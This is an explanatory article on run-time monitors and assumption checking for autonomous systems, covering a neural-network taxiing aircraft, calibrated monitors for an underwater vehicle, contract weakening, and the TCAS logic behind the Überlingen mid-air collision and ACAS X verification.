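The pooled figure overestimates the danger at noon tenfold and underestimates it at dusk by almost half. The study also gives a bound that holds for bright and dark stretches in any order, but this bound reaches 52% after only two stretches. The researchers warn that their model is coarse and that readers should not take the absolute numbers too seriously. The division into two lighting conditions is also coarse. The images labeled bright presumably include some with the aircraft's shadow and some without, and these could differ as much as noon differs from dusk.

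### Monitors with their own position estimates

The Collins Aerospace design, in which safety does not depend on the network, is an example of run-time assurance, also called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller operates the system, and a monitor checks that controller. When the monitor raises an alarm, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify takes over. ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones, describes the same arrangement.

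A monitor can watch the network's inputs, its internal values, its outputs, or the state of the whole vehicle. In Cofer's design the main monitors watch the vehicle. Each works out the cross-track error without TaxiNet, which removes the need to trust dead reckoning from the steering commands:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity measurements | By default | Good signal, correct starting position |
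| Computer vision | Detects the painted line with conventional image processing | GPS is missing or less accurate | Visible line, calibrated camera |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements | Neither of the others is available | Recent correct position, little drift |

Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data. If it does, TaxiNet can resume control after an intervention. This check is reliable only if its alarm threshold is well chosen, which requires separate measurements.

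The contingency manager, which serves as the backup, slows or stops the aircraft but does not steer it. It chooses between the two based on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked now. Slowing down reduces how far the aircraft would drift sideways while stopping. An aircraft that taxis at 10 m/s, points 10 degrees away from the centerline and brakes at 2 m/s² rolls 25 m before stopping and drifts about 4.3 m sideways. At 5 m/s it rolls about 6 m and drifts 1.1 m. The lower speed also gives TaxiNet time to recover and the monitors time to produce a more certain result, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops. This matters on a runway because a stationary aircraft may block another one.

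For the demonstrations, the engineers simulated a defect by deliberately training TaxiNet poorly. One version was trained only on morning images and then had to taxi at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitors intervened in time in both cases. Cofer's talk doesn't report the number of runs or the rates of missed and false alarms, so the demonstrations show only that the mechanism works against a defect the engineers had planted.

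The monitors are also less independent than they appear in the table. The GPS monitor takes its corrections from the computer-vision monitor, and the inertial monitor takes its starting value from one of the other two. At a runway crossing, where the markings disappear or belong to another runway, the vision monitor's conventional image processing could pick the wrong line and pass the error to the other two monitors. The inertial monitor doesn't stay accurate for long without correction, because a constant error of 0.02 m/s² in its measurements grows to a 4 m position error in 20 seconds. Still, an engineer can measure a drift rate or survey where GPS reception is poor.

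The approach has since been applied beyond taxiing. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 paper by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

### Proofs about a learned camera

Another line of research returns to verifying the whole loop, including the camera, by training a second network to imitate the camera. Given a position, this network generates the image that the camera would take there, and a verifier can analyze the image-generating network, the perception network and the controller together. Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing system in 2022 with a generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator that turns random noise into varied images. However, the noise has no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a certain range of noise doesn't establish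 which weather it covers.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the noise with a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range, which makes the proof's assumption about conditions explicit. Its generator also imitates the simulated taxiing camera better than the earlier generator, with less than a tenth of the parameters. It scored 0.904 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical pictures, compared with 0.855 for the earlier one. The task is simplified, using gray pictures of 8 × 16 pixels and a smaller network in place of the full TaxiNet.

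Since others had already verified the taxiing benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues tried their verifier on a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances (up to 60 m) and speeds (up to 30 m/s) into 10,000 combinations:

| Pictures | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray, earlier generator | Cai and colleagues (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
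| Gray, earlier generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color, new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe third has nothing to do with the camera. The benchmark's constants limit the car's braking to 7.9 m/s², and in about 32% of the starting region even full braking from the first instant would come too late. The gray result took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The verifier had not yet reached most of the unresolved color cases.

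Akinwande and colleagues say the main limitation is that their guarantees hold for the generator, and no formal result ties the generator to a camera. Its training and test images both came from simulators. Better images would not fix another limitation of this benchmark, which is that lighting and weather change only the image and leave the braking constants the same. A proof could therefore cover every degree of rain in the image and still assume a dry road.

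Most readers of such work could not check even this much. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents data for training and testing vision-based landing systems, notes that earlier studies typically rely on proprietary images or a single simulator and rarely describe their operating domain in detail.

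## Checking assumptions during operation: an underwater vehicle

The monitors on the taxiing aircraft estimated its position, while other monitors check the assumptions of a proof. This is easiest when software can read the condition directly. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) verified a cruise-control program on the assumption that the driver never accelerates in unsafe conditions and never presses both pedals at once. They generated both the run-time monitor and the proof's environment model from the same formal description, so that the monitor would check what the proof relied on. The assumptions also cut the time the proof took from about 20 minutes to under 5.

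An underwater vehicle's computer has to infer from noisy measurements whether the vehicle's position and motion satisfy the proof's assumptions. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) therefore built monitors that estimate the probability that an assumption holds, called a confidence. They combined these confidences into one estimate of whether the guarantee applies.

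### The vehicle and its two assumptions

The vehicle follows a pipeline and inspects it for cracks, a task from DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. Its side-looking sonar covers distances of 10 to 50 m, so the vehicle counts as safe at a given moment if it stays 10 to 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. A neural network steers it using measurements of its heading and distance to the pipe. In the tests, the vehicle starts 12 to 22 m from the pipe, heading 5 to 25 degrees toward it, and has to turn sharply before it comes closer than 10 m.

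The method has three steps:

1. **Verify under explicit assumptions.** Ruchkin and colleagues divide the possible states and model parameters into small boxes, discard boxes that fail in a quick simulation, and try to verify the rest. The verified boxes together form an assumption that suffices for safety. They then split it into parts that monitors can check, joined by a logical formula.
2. **Build a monitor for each part** and adjust its outputs so that they match observed frequencies.
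3. **Combine the outputs** with a function that fits the formula.

For the vehicle, the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂, so both parts must hold. A₁, the position assumption, is that the vehicle's distance and heading lie in the verified region. A₂, the dynamics assumption, is that the vehicle and its sensors behave as the model predicts, within an error bound. A stuck fin, which limits how fast the vehicle can turn, violates A₂.

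The position monitor is a particle filter. It keeps many guesses about the vehicle's distance and heading, updates each one using the dynamics model, and gives more weight to guesses that fit the measurements. Its confidence is the share of the total weight held by guesses inside the verified region. The dynamics monitor tests whether the model could have produced the last four observations.

### What makes a confidence calibrated

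A monitor is calibrated if its assumption holds about 80% of the time when its output is 0.8, and likewise for every other output. Ruchkin and colleagues measure departures from this in three ways, where M is the output and A the assumption:

- Expected calibration error: the average of |Pr(A | M) − M|.
- Maximum calibration error: the largest value of |Pr(A | M = p) − p| over all outputs p.
- Conservative calibration error: the largest value of p − Pr(A | M = p).

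Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The assumption holds in 70% of the cases where it outputs 0.9 and 80% of the cases where it outputs 0.5, so the monitor is overconfident by 0.2 in the first group and underconfident by 0.3 in the second. The expected error is 0.25 and the maximum error is 0.3. The conservative error is 0.2 because it counts only overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced this one-sided measure because underconfidence causes a false alarm, while overconfidence can hide a danger. A monitor with a conservative error of zero or less is never overconfident.

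To reduce these errors, they fit a two-parameter curve to recordings for which they know whether the assumption held. They can weight the fit to penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

Calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds in 70% of cases, a monitor that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the cases where the assumption holds from those where it doesn't. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore also report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

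### Combining 0.9 and 0.8

Suppose the position monitor outputs 0.9, the dynamics monitor outputs 0.8, and both are calibrated. Multiplying gives 0.72, and averaging with equal weights gives 0.85.

The product is correct if the two assumptions hold or fail independently. Otherwise, the probability that both hold can range from 0.7, if they never fail together, to 0.8, if the position assumption fails only when the dynamics assumption does. The average, 0.85, is above this range. Two assumptions can't be more likely to hold together than the less likely one is to hold alone, so an average is too high whenever the two confidences differ. For example, confidences of 1 and 0 average to 0.5, although one of the assumptions is certainly false.

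Averaging makes sense when both monitors estimate the same thing, as two thermometers do. The product would then be too low, because it would count the same uncertainty twice. Ruchkin and colleagues tested an average that gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less, but this can favor a monitor that hardly responds to anything.

Assumptions are not independent when their violations share a cause. Suppose a strong current violates both assumptions 10% of the time, and otherwise both hold. Each monitor correctly outputs 0.9, and the product is 0.81, but the true probability that both hold is 0.9. The low estimate causes extra false alarms, which is the safer kind of error. The error is dangerous with redundant sensors, where only one of two has to work. If each works 90% of the time, independence would imply that at least one works 99% of the time. But if they fail only in murky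 water, which disables both, the chance of losing both is 10% rather than 1%. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assuming independence may not be conservative when violations share a cause. This applies to the redundant sensors but not to two assumptions that must both hold.

The vehicle's two monitors can also be wrong for the same reason, because both use the same range measurements. If the sonar began to add 5 m to every reading, the position monitor would place a vehicle 12 m from the pipe at about 17 m. The readings would still change almost as the model predicts, so the dynamics monitor might not react either.

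Monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts can need independence assumptions too. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) monitor a robot that patrols a labyrinth and has to revisit each part before the information about that part becomes too old. Computing a single invariant for the whole labyrinth is hard, so they compute a small one for each part and check them all during the patrol. These checks are equivalent to checking the single invariant only under assumptions of independence between the parts.

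### From confidence to safety

The combined monitor estimates the probability that the assumptions hold, but an operator wants to know whether the vehicle will be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the expected calibration error with respect to safety is at most

e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

- e₁ limits how often the real vehicle is safe in runs that the model cannot produce.
- e₂ limits how often a run that the model can produce is safe even though it violates the assumptions.
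- e₃ is the combined monitor's expected calibration error with respect to the assumptions.

The proof relies on the assumptions being sufficient for safety. The probability of safety is therefore at least the probability that the assumptions hold. Any excess comes from runs that are safe despite a violated assumption, and the probability of such runs is at most e₁ + e₂. Adding the monitor's own error, e₃, completes the proof.

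Safe runs in which the assumption fails count as errors because the failure of an assumption much stricter than necessary is a poor sign of danger. For example, if a monitor for the braking car raised an alarm whenever the road allowed less than 6 m/s², it would raise one on the damp road where the car still stops in time. A weaker assumption reduces e₂, and the weakest one would remove these false alarms.

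The bound on overconfidence is simpler. For any e₁ and e₂, the combined monitor's conservative error with respect to safety is no larger than its conservative error with respect to the assumptions, because the extra safe runs only make the monitor too pessimistic.

### How well the monitors predicted safety

Ruchkin and colleagues used a detailed simulator in place of a real vehicle, and based the proof on a simpler, linear model. In 194 simulated runs, a fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck. They also tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car had to reach the top within 110 steps. One monitor checked the starting position and sensor noise, and the other checked whether the car was moving as it would on the gentler of two possible hills.

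The table shows how each method predicted safety. Logistic regression and the Bayesian method use recordings of both monitors together to learn how to combine them.

| Confidence used | Vehicle: area under curve | Vehicle: conservative error | Car: area under curve | Car: conservative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position or starting-state monitor | 0.796 | 0.316 | 0.699 | 0.456 |
| Dynamics monitor | 0.659 | 0.317 | 0.674 | 0.436 |
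| Product | 0.821 | 0.184 | 0.784 | 0.180 |
| Weighted average | 0.807 | 0.417 | 0.742 | 0.467 |
| Product squared | 0.821 | −0.044 | 0.784 | 0.175 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.143 | 0.764 | −0.018 |
| Bayesian method | 0.917 | 0.220 | 0.760 | 0.572 |

The product predicted safety better than either of its parts in both systems. For the underwater vehicle, the gain over the position monitor was small, and the product still ranked a safe moment below an unsafe one about 18% of the time. For the car, the gain was larger, and the product also had a higher area under the curve than the two methods trained on joint recordings.

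The results are consistent with the bound. After a violated assumption, the underwater vehicle was safe 6% of the time and the car 18%. Using these figures for e₁ + e₂ and adding the product's measured error with respect to the assumptions gives a bound of about 0.17 for the vehicle and 0.27 for the car. The measured errors with respect to safety were lower, at 0.11 and 0.13.

Overconfidence was harder to control. When Ruchkin and colleagues penalized it more heavily during calibration, the vehicle's conservative error fell from 0.184 to −0.08, but its expected error rose from 0.11 to 0.31, so the monitor had become far too underconfident. For the car, the conservative error hardly changed, because the dynamics monitor became more overconfident when its output was above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor for early warnings, not for the final decision about safety.

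### Promising less after an alarm

One response to an alarm is to hand over to a backup controller, as the taxiing system does. Another is to keep the same controller and weaken the guarantee. An ordinary contract requires nothing once its assumption fails. In *Contract-Driven Runtime Adaptation*, Kang, Ganlath and colleagues (2024) add a weakening operator ω to the contract, making it (A, G, ω). The operator takes the size of the violation and returns the most by which the guarantee may be weakened. If ω returns zero, the full guarantee still applies, and if it returns infinity, the contract is an ordinary one. For the braking car, ω could turn a loss of 3 m/s² of grip into a reduction of 2.5 m/s in permitted speed, so the car would be guaranteed to stop from 17.5 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

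Kang and colleagues use the example of cruise control that follows another car. The assumption is that data about the car in front arrives within 100 milliseconds. The guarantee has two parts:

- The time to collision never falls below 3 seconds.
- The gap keeps returning to 20 m or less, which helps traffic flow.

If the delay rises to 500 milliseconds, it violates the assumption by 400 milliseconds. An optimizer then looks for the smallest weakening of the guarantee that keeps the time to collision above its limit. It assumes that the car in front has been braking fully since the delay began. In the example, the permitted gap grows by 2 m, to 22 m. The larger gap reduces traffic flow somewhat, but the system still meets its safety requirement. The system restores the original guarantee when the delay returns to normal.

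They tested a similar contract in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the range sensor delayed by 3, 7, 10 or 12 samples. They ran each delay once with adaptation and once without. Without adaptation, the runs at delays of 7 and 10 samples ended in one collision and one near-collision. The adapted car avoided both. The optimizer took about 80 milliseconds on average, but it failed to find a solution more often as the delay grew. When it failed, the car went back to its original gap, so the protection was least reliable when the violation was largest. The tests show that the idea can work, but one run per setting is too few to estimate how often it does.

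Weakening the guarantee can also cause problems for any other component that depends on the original 20 m gap. Kang and colleagues have not yet studied how several such contracts interact.

When an assumption fails during operation, replacing it with a weaker one can sometimes preserve every guarantee. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, work with a class of assume-guarantee specifications from which a computer can generate a controller. In one example, a controller has to grant two devices access to a shared data channel, but never to both at once and never while the channel is locked. The specification originally assumes that the channel is never locked. After someone locks it, an earlier repair method drops this assumption, but also drops the guarantee that nobody gets access while the channel is locked. Georgescu and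 colleagues point out that a weaker assumption, that the channel always becomes available again eventually, preserves every guarantee.

But no monitor could detect a violation of that assumption, because the channel might still open later, however long it has been locked. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes this as a basic limit of monitoring, since a monitor can use only the part of a run that has already happened. Adding a deadline, such as "available again within one second", would make the assumption checkable but also stricter.

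### Conditions that are hidden or discovered too late

Many conditions have no sensor to measure them. A monitor can sometimes infer them, as the particle filter does, but the inference needs further assumptions. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) presents monitors that use assumptions about a system's timing to reach verdicts earlier and to determine whether unobserved events have occurred. For example, if a valve is assumed to open within two seconds of a command, a monitor that detects the command can conclude two seconds later that the valve is open, but this conclusion will be wrong if the valve has jammed.

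The problem is worse when a monitor receives only camera images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), the safety conditions concern distances and speeds, so a neural network has to estimate these from the images. Conformal prediction bounds the network's errors.

Even a correct alarm can come too late. Suppose a fin sticks when the underwater vehicle is 12 m from the pipe and approaching at 0.6 m/s. If the dynamics monitor needs four seconds of new measurements to detect the fault, the vehicle will be 9.6 m from the pipe and will already have violated its safety requirement. Ferrando and colleagues' cruise-control monitor has the same weakness. It logs a violation when the driver accelerates in unsafe conditions, which could cause a crash in their motorway simulation.

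The right response also depends on what the machine is doing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, notes that stopping at once can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person. An engineer who sets an alarm threshold therefore has to allow enough time to detect the problem and bring the machine to a safe state.

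### Monitors with assumptions of their own

The calibration assumes that there is no distribution shift between the calibration data and operation. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated the vehicle's monitors on runs in which a third of the vehicles could have a stuck fin. If fins stuck in one run out of a thousand at sea, the same alarm would be false much more often, and the confidences would need recalibrating.

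Recent monitors for robots have this dependence too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its alarm threshold from recordings of successful runs, which limits the rate of false alarms on new successful runs. This requires the old and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning any ordering of them would have been equally likely. For tasks not among the recordings, this condition holds only approximately. The limit also doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will miss.

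*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the current camera image with reference pictures, using a network that represents similar scenes by similar numbers. The paper adjusts the monitor's threshold so that it misses less. In a simulated navigation task, the adjustment raised the share of goal arrivals that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct from 87% to 79%. The method again needs exchangeable data, and it works poorly when the network represents two different situations in almost the same way.

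Engineers could add another monitor to test whether the data is still exchangeable. A common test works like betting that it is not, starting with one unit of money. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches 20 units. If the data is exchangeable, the probability of this ever happening is at most 5%.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found that this test can fail when it monitors a forecasting model. The model predicts 96 steps ahead, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they are scored against. Their errors are therefore nearly identical, which violates exchangeability even when conditions have not changed. In a controlled experiment, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs with independent data, as the theory allows, but in 58 or 59 of 60 with overlapping data. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the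 scoring rule was fixed and correct, but it also makes the monitor slower to detect a real change.

The opposite failure occurs when a model keeps learning. Han and colleagues found that their model adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which the monitor could no longer detect the change from the model's errors. A frozen copy of the original model kept making large errors, which gave the monitor a clearer signal. A monitor may miss some changes even when the model does not learn. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the test's statistics looking normal.

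These findings come from forecasting and theory, but they matter for vehicles that update themselves after an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) proposes such a design for machines such as a drone in a warehouse whose layout changes. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a safe system can reach from the unsafe ones. When the monitor detects that a learned certificate no longer fits, the system intervenes and uses new data to update the certificate and the controller. An engineer could keep a frozen copy for comparison, as Han and colleagues did.

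Ruchkin and colleagues list monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a long-term goal. Each added monitor has its own assumptions, so the chain has to end with a condition that someone checks in another way or accepts. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks such a condition before the system is deployed in a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues first build a model with a range for each probability of a perception error, and prove that every system within those ranges is safe with probability at least 1 − β. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the error rates there fall within the ranges.

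With β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, for example, one can be 90% confident that the system is at least 95% safe in the new place. If the new environment differs more, γ rises and the guarantee becomes less certain but does not disappear. The method has so far been applied to a simulated waypoint task and a mountain car that locates itself by camera. It also needs recordings of both the true and estimated positions, and an underwater vehicle would need better instruments than it normally carries to record its true position.

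## Traffic: collision avoidance in the air and on the road

The underwater vehicle inspects a stationary pipeline, but aircraft and cars have to avoid other vehicles, whose pilots and drivers make their own decisions. Any guarantee against collisions therefore needs an assumption about what those people will do. Such an assumption failed on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided above the German town of Überlingen, killing 71 people.

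### Two aircraft at 36,000 feet

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last defense in case air traffic controllers fail to keep them apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until the closest approach. At high altitude, it warns the crew about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

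BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs what happened. A Tupolev with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at a right angle. In Zurich, one controller was handling all the traffic from two workstations. Maintenance work had shut off his visual conflict alert and his direct telephone lines to neighboring control centers, and he noticed the conflict late.

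| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew begins to descend | TCAS: "descend"; the captain begins to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
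| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A copilot on the Tupolev who had no official duties pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Either plan alone would probably have worked. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that stayed level. TCAS would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. Its designers expected a crew to respond within 5 seconds, accelerating the aircraft at a quarter of gravity until it climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. This response would have moved each aircraft about 740 feet in 36 seconds, leaving them nearly 1,500 feet apart.

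The BFU found no sign of a TCAS malfunction in either aircraft. Viewed as a contract, the TCAS design assumes that both crews follow their advisories and guarantees that the aircraft pass at a safe vertical distance. The Tupolev's crew did not follow its advisory, so the assumption was false and TCAS satisfied the contract vacuously.

The version on board, 7.0, could reverse an advisory that was not working. A reversal would have told the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend, as the Tupolev was already doing. But the system could reverse an advisory only if several conditions held, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in the system. The two aircraft descended at almost the same height, so the height condition never held. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1*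 (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organization, lists this flaw in the reversal logic as a contributing factor in the accident.

### What the manuals told the crews

*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that the designers of the collision avoidance system expected crews to carry out an advisory at once, without asking a controller. This assumption was known, but the people who wrote rules and manuals did not consistently pass it on.

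The Tupolev's operations manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. It also prohibited any maneuver contrary to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow advisories but described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller has priority. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left the choice to the pilot's best judgment. A leaflet from European aviation authorities did tell pilots to follow TCAS when it disagreed with a controller, but the leaflet had no legal force for either airline.

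The two crews had also trained differently, which the FAA account treats as a major factor in the accident. The Boeing's pilots had practiced responding to advisories in a simulator, and their airline's program followed a clear FAA circular. The Tupolev's airline had no simulator with TCAS.

Anyone who compared these documents with the design could have found the contradiction before the accident. A similar conflict had already occurred in January 2001, when a controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend just before its TCAS told it to climb. The crew kept descending, as did a DC-10 that was following its own advisory. The pilots saw each other in time, but the 747's last-second dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO stress compliance with advisories, but their letter came a few weeks after Überlingen.

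The controller's instruction made sense if the Boeing stayed level, but that assumption was also false. He had no display showing the Boeing's advisory, and the crew could report their descent only by radio, on a frequency that was busy at first.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories even against a controller's instruction, and ICAO's procedures now require this. BFU also called for better training, at least two controllers on duty in Zurich at all times, and equipment that sends advisories to controllers automatically.

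### A system that checks whether its pilot complies

A rule can make the assumption true more often, but some pilots will still break the rule. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that most pilots whose responses were recorded around Boston did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a relatively high percentage moved in the wrong direction. The researchers also knew of 12 incidents in which TCAS reversed an advisory too late or failed to reverse it.

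They estimated from two such incidents at one airline that version 7.0 would lead to one mid-air collision in Europe every four years. With only two incidents, their 95% confidence interval for the incident rate is very wide, corresponding to anything from about one collision a year to one in 30 years.

The proposed correction had two parts:

- TCAS monitors its own aircraft's vertical speed. If the pilot is not following the advisory, the software stops predicting the path of an obedient pilot and uses the actual vertical speed instead.
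- TCAS can reverse an advisory even when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height.

The first part is a run-time monitor for the assumption that the pilot complies. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, a 2009 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, notes that engineers had to re-evaluate assumptions in the earlier reversal logic because of operating experience.

Zeitlin and colleagues report simulations of about a million encounters for each of several models of air traffic. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table shows the number of near collisions with TCAS as a percentage of the number without it.

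| Traffic model | Both crews comply | One complies, version 7.0 | One complies, corrected logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| ICAO | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

The correction helps, but compliance matters much more. Even with the new logic, near collisions are between 3.5 and 32 times as common when one crew ignores its advisory. The correction has a larger effect in the type of encounter it was designed for, where it reduced near collisions by 46%. It helps less at low altitude, where an advisory comes only 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach, leaving little time to notice that a pilot isn't following it.

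The new logic, which makes a weaker assumption about pilot compliance, performs slightly worse than the old when every pilot complies. Zeitlin and colleagues put the break-even point at about 99% compliance, well above the rate that seems realistic from the recordings.

The correction became part of version 7.1, whose standard was approved in June 2008. The European Union required that version in new aircraft from March 2012 and in older ones by December 2015, according to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a bulletin from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old advisory by climbing or descending faster. Even with version 7.1, adequate separation depends on the pilot responding as assumed in the logic, according to an FAA booklet on that version.

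### The assumptions behind ACAS X

ACAS X, the FAA's successor to TCAS, is built around a large table of scores. For a given encounter, the table holds a score for each possible advisory, and the system normally chooses the advisory with the highest score. The designers computed the scores from a probabilistic model that gives a near collision a large penalty. The model also gives every advisory a small penalty, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them too often.

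Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) studied when these advisories are safe in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, which extends their first proof, published in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The table divides its five-dimensional space of encounters into 29,212,664 regions, too many to verify directly. They therefore worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of encounters in which following that advisory prevents a near collision. They could then compare the table with these safe regions.

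In the main model, the "own" aircraft receives the advisory and the "intruder" is the other aircraft. The model uses the following assumptions.

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Horizontal motion | The intruder's velocity relative to the own aircraft stays constant |
| Intruder's vertical motion | Its rate of climb or descent stays constant |
| Pilot's delay | At most 5 seconds for a first advisory, 3 seconds for a strengthened one |
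| Pilot's response | An acceleration of at least g/4, or g/3 for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the advised rate |
| Limit on the own aircraft | Its vertical acceleration never exceeds a fixed value, usually g/2 |

The delay and acceleration values are parameters, so the proof also holds for other values, but the constant paths are part of the model. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions make the verification possible but weaken the guarantee.

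### A safe region for "climb"

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, straight toward each other. One of them, the own aircraft, receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more. For now, assume its pilot reacts immediately.

The slowest response that still complies is to accelerate upward at exactly g/4, about 8 ft/s², until the aircraft climbs at 25 ft/s, and then hold that rate. Reaching it takes 3.1 seconds. The height gained after t seconds is

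h(t) = 4t² for the first 3.1 seconds,

h(t) = 25t − 39 after that.

A pilot who responds more strongly is always at or above this slowest path, so if the path passes safely above the intruder, every permitted response does too.

If the aircraft start at a distance r and close at a speed c, the intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally at time (r − 500)/c. By then, the own aircraft has to be more than 100 feet higher:

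25t − 39 > 100, so t > 5.6 seconds.

The encounter is therefore in the safe region if r is greater than about 500 + 5.6c. At a closing speed of 1,200 ft/s (710 knots), roughly that of the aircraft at Überlingen, r must be at least 7,200 feet, or 1.2 nautical miles. A pilot who takes the full 5 seconds to react needs another 6,000 feet, for a total of 2.2 nautical miles.

Under the general definition, an intruder is safe from a climbing aircraft if, at every moment along the aircraft's slowest permitted path, the intruder is either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. Jeannin and colleagues extend this definition to descents, to aircraft that are already climbing or descending, and to paths that cross at an angle.

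The required distance in this calculation also depends heavily on the intruder's vertical speed. If the intruder starts to climb at 500 feet per minute at the moment of the advisory, the distance grows from 2.2 to 3.2 nautical miles. If it climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, no distance is enough, because the own aircraft never gets above it. The same problem occurred in the opposite direction at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended and the Boeing's correct response to its advisory did not separate them.

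### From the safe region to the real table

The theorem has the same form as Hoare's triples. If the encounter starts in the safe region, and every later advisory is safe when the system issues it, no near collision ever occurs. The theorem does not cover encounters that start outside the region. Jeannin and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

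The theorem by Jeannin and colleagues doesn't establish that ACAS X issues only safe advisories. That depends on the system's lookup table, and comparing the table with the theorem means considering at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Jeannin and colleagues examined a core component of the version then under development and found encounters in which its advisory conflicted with their theorem.

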